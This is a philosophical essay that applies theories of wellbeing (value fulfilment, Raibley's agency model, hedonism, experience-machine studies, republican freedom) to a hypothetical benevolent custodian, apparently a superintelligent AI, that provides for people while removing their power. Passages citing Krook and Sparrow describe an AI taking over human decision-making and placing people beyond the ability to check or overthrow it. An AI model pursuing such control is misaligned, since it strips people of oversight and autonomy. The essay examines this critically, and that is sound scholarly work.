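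The two philosophers once disagreed more than they do now. In 2010 Tiberius and Alexandra Plakias proposed that people do well when they are satisfied with their lives by the standard of their own values. Raibley objected that someone who values eating well might become less satisfied after watching a programme about Mediterranean cooking, although the programme would hardly have lowered their wellbeing. Tiberius's later theory avoids this objection because it bases wellbeing on whether people fulfil their values, not on how satisfied they are. The joint chapter also brings her closer to Raibley by giving agency a central place.

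Their separate theories still differ. Tiberius compares a person's life with the most fulfilling life available to that person, while Raibley compares every adult's life with the same model. Tiberius thinks health matters because nearly everyone values it and needs it to fulfil their other values, whereas Raibley considers it good in itself, even for someone who does not care about it. In their psychological theory, Tiberius and DeYoung do not list things that are good in themselves, and they allow that these may differ from person to person.

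This affects what they can say about self-sacrifice. Raibley imagines a political dissident whose protest will send her to prison for years. She is so devoted to reform that if she stayed silent, she would care about almost nothing afterwards. Protesting therefore gives her the best life she can have. On Tiberius's theory she sacrifices no wellbeing, just as Dahlia may sacrifice none by devoting herself to the climate. Raibley can say that the dissident makes a real sacrifice, because prison deprives her of health, happiness and company, which are good for her in themselves.

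They also explain self-destruction differently. Tiberius can deny that a man who wants to be badly off values being badly off in the relevant sense. Raibley grants that the man may value it, and accepts the paradox that realising this value does him some good. The man can still make his life go badly by ruining his health and peace of mind, because he loses far more than he gains from realising this one value.

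### Is the model an outside ideal?

Claudia raises a difficulty for any theory that claims to judge people by their own concerns, because it must explain why the conflict between her work and her emotions should count against her if she does not mind it. According to Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews' *Well-Being as Value Fulfillment*, Tiberius requires that people be able to recognise whatever benefits them as a benefit. Raibley is less strict. He argues that even if wellbeing as a whole must appeal to a person, its parts need not each appeal to people who have never thought carefully about what wellbeing is. This reply does not help much with Claudia, since Haybron describes her choice as thoughtful.

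The theory also resembles perfectionism, which many subjectivists reject. *Prudential Perfectionism* defines the most basic form of perfectionism as the view that the good for any kind of thing is to flourish as that kind of thing, by developing and exercising its characteristic capacities with excellence. Raibley seems to say the same about agents.

But the agency he has in mind is only the capacity to think about what to do, set ends and act to advance them. Anyone who acts on a value already uses it. The model does not specify what people should care about, so a mountaineer and a chess player can match it equally well. A perfectionist might want Ana to develop a talent for mathematics even if she had no interest in it. Raibley would see no direct benefit in this unless it helped her realise her values or do something else she wanted to do.

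Raibley wants to rule out very little in advance, even in extreme cases. He imagines a woman who values only the pleasure she gets from electrical stimulation of her brain. She lives in a concrete bunker, attached to feeding tubes, with supplies that will last for many years, and presses a button for more stimulation. He predicts that without company or a changing environment she will eventually lose the ability to think about who she wants to be, and so will no longer value anything. That prediction could be false, and he does not condemn her life as unworthy of a human being. He also concedes that a drug could benefit people if it made them truly value getting more of it, and he thinks every subjective theory must accept something similar.

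The objection is stronger against treating things that help a person succeed as parts of her wellbeing. Health helps Ana act on her values, but so might a large bank balance, and few people would call that part of her wellbeing. Raibley could limit the parts to states of the person, but he would need to explain why only those supports count. He cannot say that they count because people value them, since he thinks health is good even for people who do not value it. The most natural explanation is that being healthy is part of functioning well as an agent, a general standard that does not depend on what Ana cares about.

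The theory is only partly subjectivist. *The Subjective/Objective Distinction in Well-being* (Wall and Sobel, 2025) discusses a test on which a theory is subjectivist if it gives a grounding role to "warrantless" attitudes, roughly those that count whether or not their objects merit them. The central feature of Raibley's model passes this test, since Ana's work on the water supply is good for her because she cares about it, whether or not it deserves her care. But health, coherence and length of life do not depend on her attitudes in this way. Raibley leaves open whether his theory is ultimately subjective.

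Infants pose a separate problem. Lin, in *Sophisticated Theories of Welfare*, argues that theories requiring a sophisticated mind are false of newborn babies, and that we should therefore think they are false of adults too. Raibley suggests that a child is doing well if it is well equipped to become a flourishing agent as an adult. But relieving the pain of a baby who will die within a week is plainly good for the baby, even though it cannot help the baby become such an adult. Raibley could add that pain is bad in itself for anyone, but then functioning as an agent would not be the whole of wellbeing. His model is more believable as an account of much of what makes an adult's life go well.

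Several of the disputed parts of the model count in favour of custody for Ana. If the custodian keeps her healthy, cheerful and alive for a long time, Raibley must treat her health, cheerfulness and long life as direct benefits, not just as pleasant conditions. Her main loss is in realising what she values through her own activity, which is the feature that depends most on her own attitudes. A critic who accepted only that feature would still have to count this loss, but would have fewer benefits to weigh against it.

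## Why value fulfilment can fall while pleasure rises

A custodian can make Ana's days more pleasant by giving her things such as good food, free time and relief from pain, but it can't give her success at things that count only if she does them herself. Raibley thinks this difference favours a theory based on values, since many people believe that high wellbeing should be hard to achieve. Pleasure is fairly easy to get, and people can become more satisfied by lowering their standards, but they can't easily change what they really care about. A life can therefore become more pleasant while the person fulfils less of what they value.

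The argument that custody does this to people like Ana has four premises:

1. Many people value things whose standards of success include deciding, contributing or being needed.
2. Custody puts those standards out of reach.
3. Failing at something one values lowers wellbeing in proportion to how much one values it.
4. Extra pleasure makes up for the failure only so far as the person values pleasure.

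If all four are true, custody can leave people worse off even though they feel better. Whether a particular person ends up worse off depends on how much they care about what they lose and how much the rest of their life improves.

### Ana's scores

The figures below are imaginary. Tiberius warns against adding up values like this because they overlap and depend on one another, so the sums only illustrate the structure of the argument. Each value has a weight for its importance to Ana and a score from 0 to 1 for how far she fulfils it, and its points are the weight times the score. The table assumes the mildest kind of custody, public powerlessness.

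| Value | Importance | Fulfilment when free | Fulfilment under custody | Points when free | Points under custody |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Family | 5 | 0.7 | 0.8 | 3.5 | 4.0 |
| Work on the town's water | 4 | 0.6 | 0 | 2.4 | 0 |
| A share in governing | 3 | 0.5 | 0 | 1.5 | 0 |
| Music | 3 | 0.5 | 0.7 | 1.5 | 2.1 |
| Comfort | 2 | 0.5 | 1 | 1.0 | 2.0 |
| Total | 17 | | | 9.9 | 8.1 |

Ana has more time for her family and her piano, is perfectly comfortable, and, we can suppose, feels more pleasure than before. These improvements add 2.1 points, but losing her work and her share in governing takes away 3.9. The custodian can't close the gap by making her more comfortable, because comfort already scores the maximum of 1 and is worth only two points to her.

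Other weights can reverse the order. If work mattered to Ana only a quarter as much, both lives would score 8.1. Suppose her sister Marta cares about family, music and comfort as much as Ana does, but gives her job an importance of 1 and has no interest in governing. With the same fulfilment scores as Ana, Marta has 6.6 points when free and 8.1 under custody. The sisters have the same total under custody because a value with a fulfilment score of zero adds nothing, however important it is. But Ana has more at stake, so comparing each total with the most that each sister could have is more informative. Under custody, Ana falls from 58 to 48 per cent of her maximum, while Marta rises from 60 to 74 per cent of hers.

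The degree of powerlessness matters as much as the weights. In a managed private life, where the custodian picks the family's homes and Ana's fellow musicians, family might score 0.6 and music 0.4, for a total of 6.2. Under futility they might score 0.3 and 0.1, for a total of 3.8, more than half from comfort. A hedonist would rate all three kinds of custody equally if they felt the same. The theories would differ even more if complete failure scored below zero.

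### Who values having a part in things?

Tiberius thinks that almost everyone values meaningful work, but people can value it in different ways. If Ana cared only that the town had safe water, whoever supplied it, her work would score 1 under custody and her total would rise to 12.1. The argument therefore depends on people whose own standards include playing a part. This assumption is weaker than Raibley's claim that people benefit from realising a value only if they contribute to it themselves.

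Many people have such standards. Most parents want to bring up their children themselves, not just to have them brought up well. But people often want to decide things only because they expect a better result. Dykstra, Exley and colleagues (2025) note that confident people may insist on choosing because they worry about what others would choose for them, while less confident people may leave the choice to someone better informed. People who want control only for the sake of better results lose nothing by giving it to a custodian that always chooses well.

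The number of people the argument applies to therefore depends on what custody takes away. Few people would list a share in governing among the main things in their lives. Far more care about running their own household, and hardly anyone would be content if nothing they did made any difference. So the claim that many people value having a part in things is most doubtful under public powerlessness and most secure under futility.

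### What custody puts out of reach

Public powerlessness rules out success at governing and at any job on which the town's safety depends. People can still decide how they live at home, contribute to a choir, or be the person a friend wants to talk to. In a managed private life, people have much less to decide but can still contribute. For example, a couple can bring up a child well in a house that someone else chose. All three standards go unmet only under futility, though even then a child may still want its own mother.

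People can also fulfil the same value in different ways. In *How Theories of Well-Being Can Help Us Help*, Tiberius describes Jane, who values creativity and accomplishment and has devoted herself to writing novels, for which she has no talent. A friend who wanted to help would ask whether Jane could practise another art or find the creative side of something she is good at. If Ana values useful work in general, she might teach teenagers how pumps operate or mend her neighbours' instruments, and a score of zero would be too low. If she specifically values keeping this town's water safe, zero is right as long as she holds the value in that form.

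### Does the loss match the importance?

Raibley's episode view measures the harm only by how important Ana's work is to her. This could understate her loss, because her work may also support other things she values, such as friendships with colleagues and her children's respect. It could also overstate the loss if she had been working so hard that her music and family suffered.

One of Raibley's own examples raises a more serious difficulty. A man in the United States wants people to stop clear-cutting the Brazilian rainforest but does nothing about it, perhaps because he believes he can do nothing. Raibley says the man does not value protecting the forest in the relevant sense, because a person's values guide what they plan and do. After ten years of custody, Ana no longer makes plans about the water supply either. If she therefore no longer values the work, she is no longer failing at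 it, and her loss has disappeared even though nothing in her life has improved.

That would be the wrong result, because a prisoner who makes no plans to see his children when the prison allows no visits has not stopped valuing them. It is better to count what people would do if they could. Unlike the man in the example, Ana acted on her value for years and would go back to the waterworks tomorrow if the custodian let her. But if someone grows up under custody and never has the chance to act, it may be hard to tell a frustrated value from an idle wish.

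### What pleasure can make up for

On Tiberius's theory, pleasure usually contributes a lot to wellbeing, because nearly everyone values enjoying life and because part of fulfilling a value is continuing to feel positively about it. But pleasure contributes only through what the person values, so someone who thinks amusement is trivial gains little from an endless supply of it.

Raibley can't accept this premise as it stands, because in his model happiness benefits people even if it is not among their values. If custody made Ana happier in his sense, we would have to add points for that, and adding more than 1.8 would reverse the order of her two lives. He gives no weights that would rule this out. But he treats realising one's values as central, and a person could have plenty of amusements without the lasting good cheer and engagement that he calls happiness. So on his theory a large rise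 in pleasure may bring only a small rise in happiness, but the argument is less secure than on Tiberius's.

### The hedonist's defence

A hedonist can reject the whole argument by denying that anything can be bad for Ana if it never affects how her life feels. On this view, winning a Nobel Prize makes a life better if it brings pleasure, and losing a seat on the council makes a life worse if it brings boredom, humiliation or fear of the custodian. Hedonists can therefore accept that powerlessness is harmful, but only to the extent that it causes suffering or prevents pleasure, which depends on how people feel when others provide for them.

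The hedonist can also explain why other people think Ana has lost more than this. In ordinary life, people who lose control soon lose other things too, so we learn to dread powerlessness itself. Custody removes the usual consequences, but the dread may remain. We may also be judging how much good her life does for others, rather than her wellbeing. Supplying a town with clean water is admirable, and her life may seem worse to us without that work.

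One reply is that Ana's grief is about her work, not her feelings. If hedonism is true, a pill that removed the grief and changed nothing else would solve her problem completely. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Experience Machine*, Hindriks and Douven (2018) asked people about a pill that greatly improves how a person feels without altering their perception of the world, and 53 per cent preferred to have it. Nearly half would rather have feelings that fit their situation.

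In *A Hedonic Subjectivism*, Pallies (2025) defends a position between the two sides, on which a thing that displeases someone is itself bad for them, as well as the unpleasant feeling. Ana's exclusion from the council would harm her for as long as it displeased her, and the harm would be greater than a hedonist allows. If she took the pill and no longer minded, this harm would end, whereas on Tiberius's and Raibley's theories she could still be failing at something she values.

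### The experience machine

The best-known argument against hedonism is a thought experiment by the philosopher Robert Nozick. In it, a machine can give you any experiences you like for the rest of your life, such as writing a great poem or loving someone who loves you back. Once inside, you will not remember entering. Everyone else can use a machine too, so nobody needs you to stay outside. If wellbeing depends only on the quality of experience, you would do best to plug in.

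Most people asked Nozick's question say they would not plug into the experience machine. *Nozick's experience machine is dead, long live the experience machine!* (Weijers 2013) reports that 84 per cent of 79 first-year students chose reality. Among professional philosophers, 77 per cent say they would stay out, and 13 per cent accept hedonism. Critics of hedonism argue that the best explanation for these choices is that contact with reality is good for people in itself.

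Felipe De Brigard tested a different explanation in 2010. He asked people to imagine learning that their whole life so far had taken place inside a machine, and to say whether they wanted to leave. He found that 87 per cent preferred to stay if the life outside was in a maximum-security prison, and 50 per cent if it was the life of a multimillionaire artist in Monaco. When people were told only that life outside was not at all like the life they knew, 59 per cent preferred to stay. If people simply valued reality, more of them should have wanted to leave. De Brigard concluded that they are attached to whatever life they already have, an effect psychologists call *status quo bias*. In *Reality Doesn't Matter* (2025), he still defends this explanation and adds that people may be avoiding risk.

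These results are weaker than they first appear. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy emphasizes that only 13 per cent chose reality, but that figure comes from the version in which reality was a prison. Each version had just 24 participants. Basil Smith objected that anyone leaving the machine would also lose all their relationships, which is a good reason to stay rather than a bias. In Smith's own test, on a more varied group, a similar 71 per cent chose to stay. However, that test also emphasized having to start life again outside.

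Weijers tried to remove the bias in both directions. Participants advised a stranger, Boris, who had spent half his life in a machine and half in reality, had not noticed the switches, and had enjoyed the machine far more. Of 82 participants, about 55 per cent said the machine would be best for him, compared with the 16 per cent who would enter Nozick's machine themselves. Weijers concluded that this fairer case gives no strong evidence for or against theories that base wellbeing only on experience.

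Attachment to the status quo accounts for only part of the change. Of the difference of about 40 percentage points, Weijers (2018), in *Experience Machine Experiments*, attributes 16 points to removing irrelevant details, 12 to having people choose for a stranger, and 12 to neutralising the status quo. About a third of the students who refused Nozick's machine ignored some part of the description, for example by worrying that the machine might break down.

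Philosophers make the same mistakes. In *The experience machine and the expertise defense*, Löhr reports evidence against the idea that expertise protects them from bias. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's summary, 46 per cent of the philosophers who chose reality had imagined the case incorrectly, compared with 39 per cent of other people. The philosophers' answers to different versions of the case were only slightly more consistent than other people's.

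Another weakness of the choice about Boris is that one life offers much more pleasure than the other. Someone could think reality matters and still recommend the machine because they think the extra pleasure matters more. Rowland (2017) therefore made the two lives equally happy in *Our Intuitions about the Experience Machine*. Of 81 participants, 73 said Boris should choose the real one. Of the other eight, seven had either ticked the wrong box or believed the machine would be safer or more pleasant.

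Rowland gave participants no way to answer that the two lives were equally good, as a hedonist would want to. But when the 73 participants explained their choices, only one said that it made no difference. A better objection is that participants give up no pleasure by choosing the real life in this version, so even someone who is 95 per cent sure that hedonism is true should choose that life, in case hedonism is false. The result is good evidence that most people give reality some weight, but that weight could be very small.

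*Experience machines, conflicting intuitions and the bipartite characterization of well-being* (2018) offers an explanation that fits all these results. It proposes that people thinking about the machine work out what they would gain and lose, rather than report what has value in itself. This would explain why their answers change with the amount of pleasure on offer and with what they would have to leave behind.

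Arrieta and Bolte (2023), in *Red or Blue Pill*, ran a different kind of experiment, without the machine. Participants made decisions for another participant, called Alex, who had preferences between two objects. The researchers could change whether Alex's preference was satisfied without changing what he believed. In *What You Don't Know May Hurt You*, Arrieta Zefferino reports that 42 per cent of participants treated Alex's welfare as independent of his beliefs, 22 per cent treated it as depending only on his beliefs, and 29 per cent cared about both. So about seven in ten thought something could be good or bad for Alex without his knowing. The method assumes that people choose for others as they would for themselves.

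If common judgements are evidence about wellbeing, these studies together count against the claim that only experience matters to it. They don't show that custody is bad for anyone, because Nozick's machine replaces real friends and achievements with illusions, whereas Ana's family is real and she knows exactly what she has lost. The machine is also a problem for theories based on attitudes. *The Experience Machine* (Bramble, 2016) questions the common view that the machine refutes hedonism and leaves desire theories untouched. Some people want to plug in, and desire theorists seem to have to say that the machine would be good for them. Tiberius faces a similar result if someone has appropriate values that concern only experience, and she would also have to say that custody suits that person very well.

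### How much happiness counts

The best evidence for the hedonist comes from studies of how people judge other people's lives. *Happiness and well-being* (Kneer and Haybron, 2024) describes a man who is cheerful only because he does not know that his family and friends despise him. When participants judged how well he was doing, or whether he had a good life, his state of mind mattered much more than the facts he did not know. But those facts affected these judgements more than they affected judgements of whether he was happy.

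Bronsteen, Leiter and colleagues, in *The Folk Theory of Well-Being*, compared happiness with getting what one wants. In one version of a story, Jenny teaches ballet in a small town and goes bowling with her friends. She is happy, but she has always wanted to be a famous ballerina in Paris and still does. In another version, she is that ballerina and would choose the same life again, but she feels bad from morning to night. Participants rated, on a scale from 1 to 7, how well her life was going. Across this and similar stories about other professions, characters who were happy without having what they wanted averaged 5.6, while unhappy characters who had what they wanted averaged 3.7.

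The happy Jenny looks rather like Ana under custody, and most people think her life is going well. A value-fulfilment theorist can largely agree, because the teacher has real pupils and enjoys her work, and a place among celebrities in Paris may be more of a wish than a value. The ballerina resembles Claudia, the unhappy attorney, and both Tiberius and Raibley count such misery against a life. A fairer test would compare two cheerful people, one who succeeds at what she values and one who fails. An earlier experiment by Bronsteen and colleagues came closer, describing successful people who were equally happy in their careers but had wanted those careers to different degrees. Those who had always wanted the career received an average rating of 6.5, and those who had never wanted it received 5.6. The difference is clear but modest, and the second group's rating was still well above the middle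 of the scale.

These ratings suggest that most people's judgement of Ana's life under public powerlessness would fall somewhere between those of the two theories. They would think she had lost something, but not that her life had become bad. Bronsteen and colleagues also suggest that happiness may matter most to people who have little of it, and that other things may matter relatively more in a comfortable life. If so, extra pleasure would do less for Ana than for someone in misery, although the experiments were not designed to test this idea.

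### The values that survive custody

Critics can accept all four premises and still object that the argument exaggerates. Much of what people care about most, such as family, friendship, faith and art, requires no power over public life. People without that power may have more time for these, as Marta does, and their lives may go better even according to the theories that are supposed to condemn custody.

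Some evidence suggests that people value living in reality largely because of their relationships with other people. Weijers asked 140 Americans whether it would be best for them to accept a permanent place in an experience machine, and 42 per cent said yes. Among another 101 who read that all their family and friends had already entered their own machines and could never be in contact with them again, 68 per cent said yes. Custody leaves those relationships in place, so people may lose much less under it than they would in Nozick's machine.

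The objection also applies to people who do care about public life, because most of them have little power to lose. In the table, Ana scored 0.5 for her share in governing when free, which might suit a town councillor. An ordinary voter might score 0.1. With that score, Ana's total when free would be 8.7, only slightly above her 8.1 under custody.

But even the surviving values may be only partly fulfilled. Some parents value providing for their children as well as spending time with them, and under custody the children would have everything they needed without their parents' help. If providing were a large part of what family meant to Ana, family might score 0.5 instead of 0.8, and her total would fall from 8.1 to 6.6. A believer can still pray, but if her faith requires her to feed the hungry, she will have nobody to feed. A composer can write as much as he likes, but he may have hoped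 that people would need his music, and the custodian already gives them more than they could listen to.

How much of a value survives depends on the standards each person attaches to it. A retired man who mainly wants to see his grandchildren and sing in church could well be better off under public powerlessness than before. A surgeon who has built her life around saving patients could be far worse off, even if she never feels pain again. Ana is between them, and her imaginary scores leave her somewhat worse off. In a managed private life, the retired man might lose too, if the custodian decided how often he saw his grandchildren or which church he could attend. Under futility, nearly everyone would lose a great deal, although the retired man could still enjoy his grandchildren's company, which doesn't depend on getting anything done.

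## Goods supplied by another, and dependence on goodwill

Ana's scores so far have included her warm house and good food as successes, although the custodian provides both. Raibley's theory gives a reason not to count them. The custodian could also take away even what Ana achieves by her own efforts, which may count against custody too.

### Realising a value through one's own activity

Raibley counts a value as realised only if the person's own activity helped to bring the result about. Suppose a man wants the clear-cutting of the Brazilian rainforest to stop, does nothing about it, and then hears that it has stopped. Raibley denies that this does him any direct good. If the man had instead planned some of his life around the forest and raised money for charities that helped to save it, Raibley holds that he would benefit, although he might lose overall if his other values suffered.

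The same requirement applies to goods at home. Ana values comfort, but under custody she neither heats her house nor earns the money for heating. If she contributes nothing to her comfort, it is worth no points, and her total falls from 8.1 to 6.1. Her total when free stays at 9.9, because she worked for the comfort she had then. The gap between her two lives grows from 1.8 points to 3.8. Her sister Marta, who seemed to gain from custody, now loses by it, because her total under custody also drops to 6.1, below the 6.6 she had when free.

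Taking away both points is probably too strict. Ana does something when she runs a bath and enjoys it, and Raibley thinks people realise some values by enjoying an activity. Good food and sleep also keep her healthy, and his theory counts health as a direct benefit.

The requirement is open to question. Suppose a mother wants more than anything for her son to recover from an illness, and doctors cure him while she waits at home. Most people would say that the cure is good for her. Raibley can count her happiness and her renewed chance to bring up her son, but not the cure itself. Tiberius's own theory can count the cure, because one standard of success as a parent is that the child is healthy. It can also count Ana's comfort in full, however that comfort comes about. Raibley, by contrast, told the University of Kansas that Aristotle's idea of wellbeing as an activity, not a state, had stuck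 with him.

Raibley (2011), in *Happiness is not Well-Being*, makes a similar distinction about peace of mind. People who achieve calm through meditation and self-discipline are realising something they value, and the calm benefits them directly. Effortless calm like that produced by soma, the drug in Aldous Huxley's novel *Brave New World*, does not benefit them directly, because it makes them passive. So if the custodian put something soothing in the water, Ana might feel as calm as someone who meditates without benefiting in the same way.

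### How much help is too much?

Raibley requires only some causal contribution, which seems too easy a condition to meet. If the custodian designed, built and maintained a new waterworks and then let Ana press the button that started it, Ana would meet the condition. Raibley mentions that the theory could make the benefit depend on how much of a person's activity is devoted to a result, or on how much the person contributes to it. With either change, pressing the button would benefit Ana very little.

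Measuring each person's share of the result would give implausible verdicts in other cases. A scientist who spent ten years in a team of thousands developing a vaccine may have contributed a tiny fraction of it, yet it could be the great success of her life. Raibley explicitly counts contributions to group efforts. It is therefore more plausible to measure how much of their own skill and effort people put in, provided that it contributes to the result.

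A person can also contribute to a result without being needed for it. A surgeon who removes an appendix has treated the patient, even if an equally good surgeon was free next door. Similarly, if Ana mends a pump while the custodian waits to step in if she fails, she has still mended it, although the town would have had safe water anyway. Raibley's requirement therefore allows her some success even under futility, as long as the custodian lets her do the work. If the custodian purifies the water whatever she does, she contributes nothing. If Ana wants the town to need her, mending the pump does not achieve that in either case.

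### Tasks that the custodian sets

A custodian could arrange work for Ana to give her something to do. On Raibley's theory, such work could still contribute to her wellbeing. He thinks people can realise their values by filling a socially defined role, and that what they do need not be difficult or original. A pupil who learns to play a piece set by a music teacher has still achieved something.

But it matters how the custodian arranges the work. If it gives Ana a control panel not connected to anything, she achieves nothing, however busy she feels. If it breaks a valve every night so that she can mend it in the morning, she does mend a valve, but the town is no safer than if the custodian had left the valve alone. She might enjoy this as a puzzle, but it would not fulfil her wish to keep the town's water safe.

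The custodian could instead hand Ana a working pump and leave her to run it. This comes much closer to her old job, but a custodian that reliably meets people's needs will step in before anyone drinks bad water. It can let people fail only where failure leaves nobody in need, such as in running a choir, a brewery or the fountain in the square. Someone who wants interesting work and good colleagues might find all they want in such work. Ana could find much of what she wants there, but she could not be the person who keeps her neighbours safe.

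### Is Ana's success stable?

On Raibley's model, Ana's wellbeing also depends on whether her success would survive a change in circumstances. Suppose Ana's family life and music are going well under custody, through her own efforts. The custodian could end both at any time, so it is unclear whether she is stably disposed to succeed.

One answer is that she is not, because if the custodian changed its mind, she would lose everything, and no skill or foresight of hers could prevent it. Raibley calls success unstable when people lack the health to sustain it, and success that lasts only as long as someone else allows it seems unstable too.

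One could instead answer that custody makes Ana's success safer. Raibley considers only "nearby" possibilities, and a reliable custodian may be very unlikely to change its mind. Suppose that Ana, when free, has a 2 per cent chance each year of an illness, war or slump that ruins what she cares about most, and that under custody the only such danger is a 0.1 per cent chance each year that the custodian turns against people. Over thirty years, her risk of ruin is about 45 per cent when free and 3 per cent under custody. These figures are invented and leave out how bad each disaster would be. After an illness or a slump, people can often rebuild with their neighbours' help, but if the custodian stopped providing, everyone would be in trouble at once.

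Raibley's own reasoning supports the second answer if the custodian is reliable. If unrealised possibilities matter because the future is uncertain, very unlikely ones should matter little. But Ana has no good way to find out how reliable the custodian is. It has treated her well so far, and a custodian that planned to stop next year might have done the same.

A third answer is that the custodian's reliability is not part of Ana's wellbeing. In *Happiness is not Well-Being*, Raibley locates the disposition to succeed mainly in a person's own body, habits and emotions. Connections to other people are at least a "distal support", which may benefit a person directly or only through its effects. If we treat the custodian as an outside support, its protection adds nothing directly to Ana's wellbeing and its power to withdraw that protection takes nothing away, because she is as healthy and capable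 as she was the day before custody began.

Ana may not stay that way. In *When Autonomy Breaks*, Krook (2025) imagines an AI that acts in humanity's best interests and in effect places everyone under a conservatorship, the legal arrangement in which a guardian makes decisions for someone who cannot. Because the AI decides better than people do, they hand over more and more decisions and gradually lose the ability to think critically, make choices and care for one another. On Raibley's theory, this would harm Ana even if the custodian never turned against her. The danger is greatest in a managed private life, because under public powerlessness people still run their own households and have to settle their own quarrels, which gives them regular practice in using these abilities.

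Contentment can also leave people unable to cope. Raibley describes Robert, who has lost his job and takes an antidepressant that makes him permanently cheerful. When the bank tells him he is about to lose his house, he chuckles, and when his brother dies, he suggests going to a film. Raibley thinks Robert is doing badly because his emotions no longer move him to protect what he values. If custody made Ana as carefree as Robert, her disposition to succeed would be weaker, although she might not notice until something went wrong.

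### Are the pets of kind owners worse off?

Sparrow objects to dependence on goodwill for a different reason. He relies on Philip Pettit, the leading modern defender of republicanism. According to this political theory, people are free only if nobody dominates them. Pettit defines one agent as dominating another to the extent that it can interfere in some of the other's choices on an arbitrary basis. Power is arbitrary if nothing forces its holder to respect the interests of the people it affects, as those people see them.

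Domination does not require actual interference. *Domination and Subordination* (Pettit, 2026) gives the example of an employer who could fire workers for speaking out about the government but lets them say what they like. The workers speak freely only because the employer permits it, so they are still dominated. *Republican Freedom in Choice, Person and Society* (Pettit, 2024) describes freedom as not being subject to the will of another, "even a benevolent other".

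Sparrow considers whether a sufficiently friendly AI could avoid dominating people. He argues that consulting them before it acted would not be enough, because people must also be able to stop a ruler who fails to convince them. They could not overthrow a superintelligence the way citizens can ultimately overthrow a government. Sparrow also considers an AI that is guaranteed never to want to harm anyone. He admits that this case stretches republican ideas to their limits, but he still thinks people would be unfree, because the AI could harm them if it wanted to. They would be free only if it could not act against their interests, and he doubts that anyone could impose such a limit on a superintelligence.

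This is an argument about freedom, which republicans distinguish from wellbeing. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Republicanism* describes a slave who learns to read his master's moods and so suffers less interference. This improves his wellbeing in some respect but makes him no freer. The entry adds that a reform limiting masters' power would make slaves freer but might not leave them better off overall. Sparrow even allows that there might be circumstances in which people should agree to become an AI's pets.

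To conclude that custody makes people's lives go worse, we need the further premise that being under another's unchecked power is bad for a person. One could defend this premise by including freedom in an objective list of goods, but Tiberius's theory does not allow that. Raibley's model does include some goods that people need not value, such as the ability to resist social pressure and judge independently. However, that ability is a trait of the person, and someone can have it while living under another's power.

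One could instead appeal to the effects of domination. Sparrow expects people would try to please the AI, as dogs and cats please their owners, and might live in fear that it would turn against them. Worrying about how it would react would also make it harder for them to plan. But these effects may not occur, and Pettit emphasises that people can be dominated without knowing it or feeling anything about it. The people in the custody case are comfortable, so the effects on them may be small.

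The version of this argument that best fits Tiberius's and Raibley's theories appeals to the value many people place on not being at anyone's mercy. If Ana values this, custody frustrates that value however kindly the custodian treats her. The argument gives no reason to think Marta is worse off if she doesn't value it. We should also avoid counting Ana's loss twice, since wanting a share in governing may partly be a wish not to be at anyone's mercy.

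Krook makes a much stronger claim, that no reward can adequately compensate for a loss of autonomy. In support, he discusses slave owners who defended slavery by saying that their slaves were happy. Frederick Douglass, who had escaped from slavery, answered that slaves sang most when they were most unhappy. This is a strong reply to the slave owners, but a hedonist can accept it, since it means that the slaves were miserable. It does not show that losing autonomy harms someone who really is content.

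Parents are a problem for the premise because young children depend almost entirely on their parents' goodwill and may still do very well. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the question is whether children would be worse off if their parents had less arbitrary power but the relationship were otherwise the same. Its answer is that they probably would not, and that legal rights for children were an improvement. A similar test for custody would compare Ana's life with one in which she had the same comforts and could also challenge the custodian's decisions. Most people would prefer the second life, but they might want it as insurance against bad treatment, just as children's rights are valuable partly because some parents are cruel. The test therefore gives only weak support to the claim that domination is bad for people in itself.

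### Everyone depends on others

An obvious objection to both Sparrow and Raibley is that free people also depend on others and on luck. If depending on others were enough to make a life go badly, nobody's life would ever have gone well. Even before custody, Ana relied on her employer, doctors, courts and peace.

Simpson (2017), in *The Impossibility of Republican Freedom*, raises a related objection to Pettit. To be free from domination by their government, the people must be able to resist it. But a people with that much power could also dominate any individual, so nobody can be free in Pettit's sense. Lovett and Pettit, in *Preserving Republican Freedom*, describe this as the charge that the republican idea of freedom is self-defeating.

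Pettit answers that an existing agent that can interfere with someone is different from people who might one day join together and become able to. Even if all Ana's neighbours would happily act against her, they do not dominate her unless they know that the others would support them. Pettit also distinguishes being independent of another's will from being self-sufficient. A farmer who needs rain is not self-sufficient, but the rain has no will that the farmer could be subject to. The custodian, in contrast, already exists, has power over everyone and knows that it does.

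This answer works better for freedom than for wellbeing. Pettit separates the worry that someone will probably interfere from the worry that they have the power to interfere, which remains however unlikely they are to use it. Raibley's argument about nearby possibilities supports only the first worry. As Goldwater explains, Carter and Kramer think that unfreedom, too, depends only on how likely interference is. On their view, a very reliable custodian's mere power to interfere would take away little of people's freedom.

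Custody nevertheless differs from ordinary dependence in important ways. Pettit reports the philosopher Niko Kolodny's list of conditions that make unequal power less objectionable: the inequality may be brief, affect only part of life or be easy to escape, or the people involved may be equals in some deeper way. Ana's dependence on her employer met several of these conditions. She could look for another job or take a dispute to court, and the employer had no say over her music. The employer also needed her skills, which gave her some bargaining power. Custody is permanent, reaches everything she has and offers no way out, and the custodian needs nothing from her. Kolodny's complaint is about inequality between human beings, so it may not apply to an AI, but his list still helps explain why most people can live with ordinary dependence.

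These differences also affect wellbeing on Raibley's theory, because people who can challenge a decision or leave have a way to respond when others let them down. Raibley counts being ready to cope with likely setbacks as part of being stably disposed to succeed. When Ana was free, she could have survived losing her job, but now she has no plan or ability that would help if the custodian turned against her. How much this lack lowers her wellbeing depends on how likely the custodian is to turn against her. Even with a very reliable custodian, a free life has an advantage in this respect, though possibly a small one.

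The custodian could reduce people's dependence without giving up any of its power. Suppose it let Ana and some of her neighbours move to a valley where they grew their own food and ran their own water supply, and promised not to help. Ana's work would again keep people safe, she would earn her own comfort, and the valley could feed itself if the custodian stopped supplying everyone else. Sparrow would say she was no freer than before, because the custodian could still take the valley back, but on Raibley's theory she could be much better off.

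## A less good life or a life worse than none

In Ana's first scores, a value she completely failed to fulfil counted as zero. On that assumption, custody can make her life less good but never bad. If failure is bad in itself, the same life might be worse for her than no life at all. Deciding between these assumptions requires an account of *ill-being*, the part of a theory of wellbeing that specifies what is directly bad for a person.

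### What could make a life bad

In *An Introduction to Ill-Being*, Shelly Kagan (2014) challenged philosophers' long-held assumption that knowing what is good for people would also tell them what is bad for people. If knowledge is good for people, for example, the matching bad might be ignorance or it might be false belief. Ignorance is a poor candidate, because everyone is ignorant of infinitely many truths, yet nobody's life is infinitely bad as a result.

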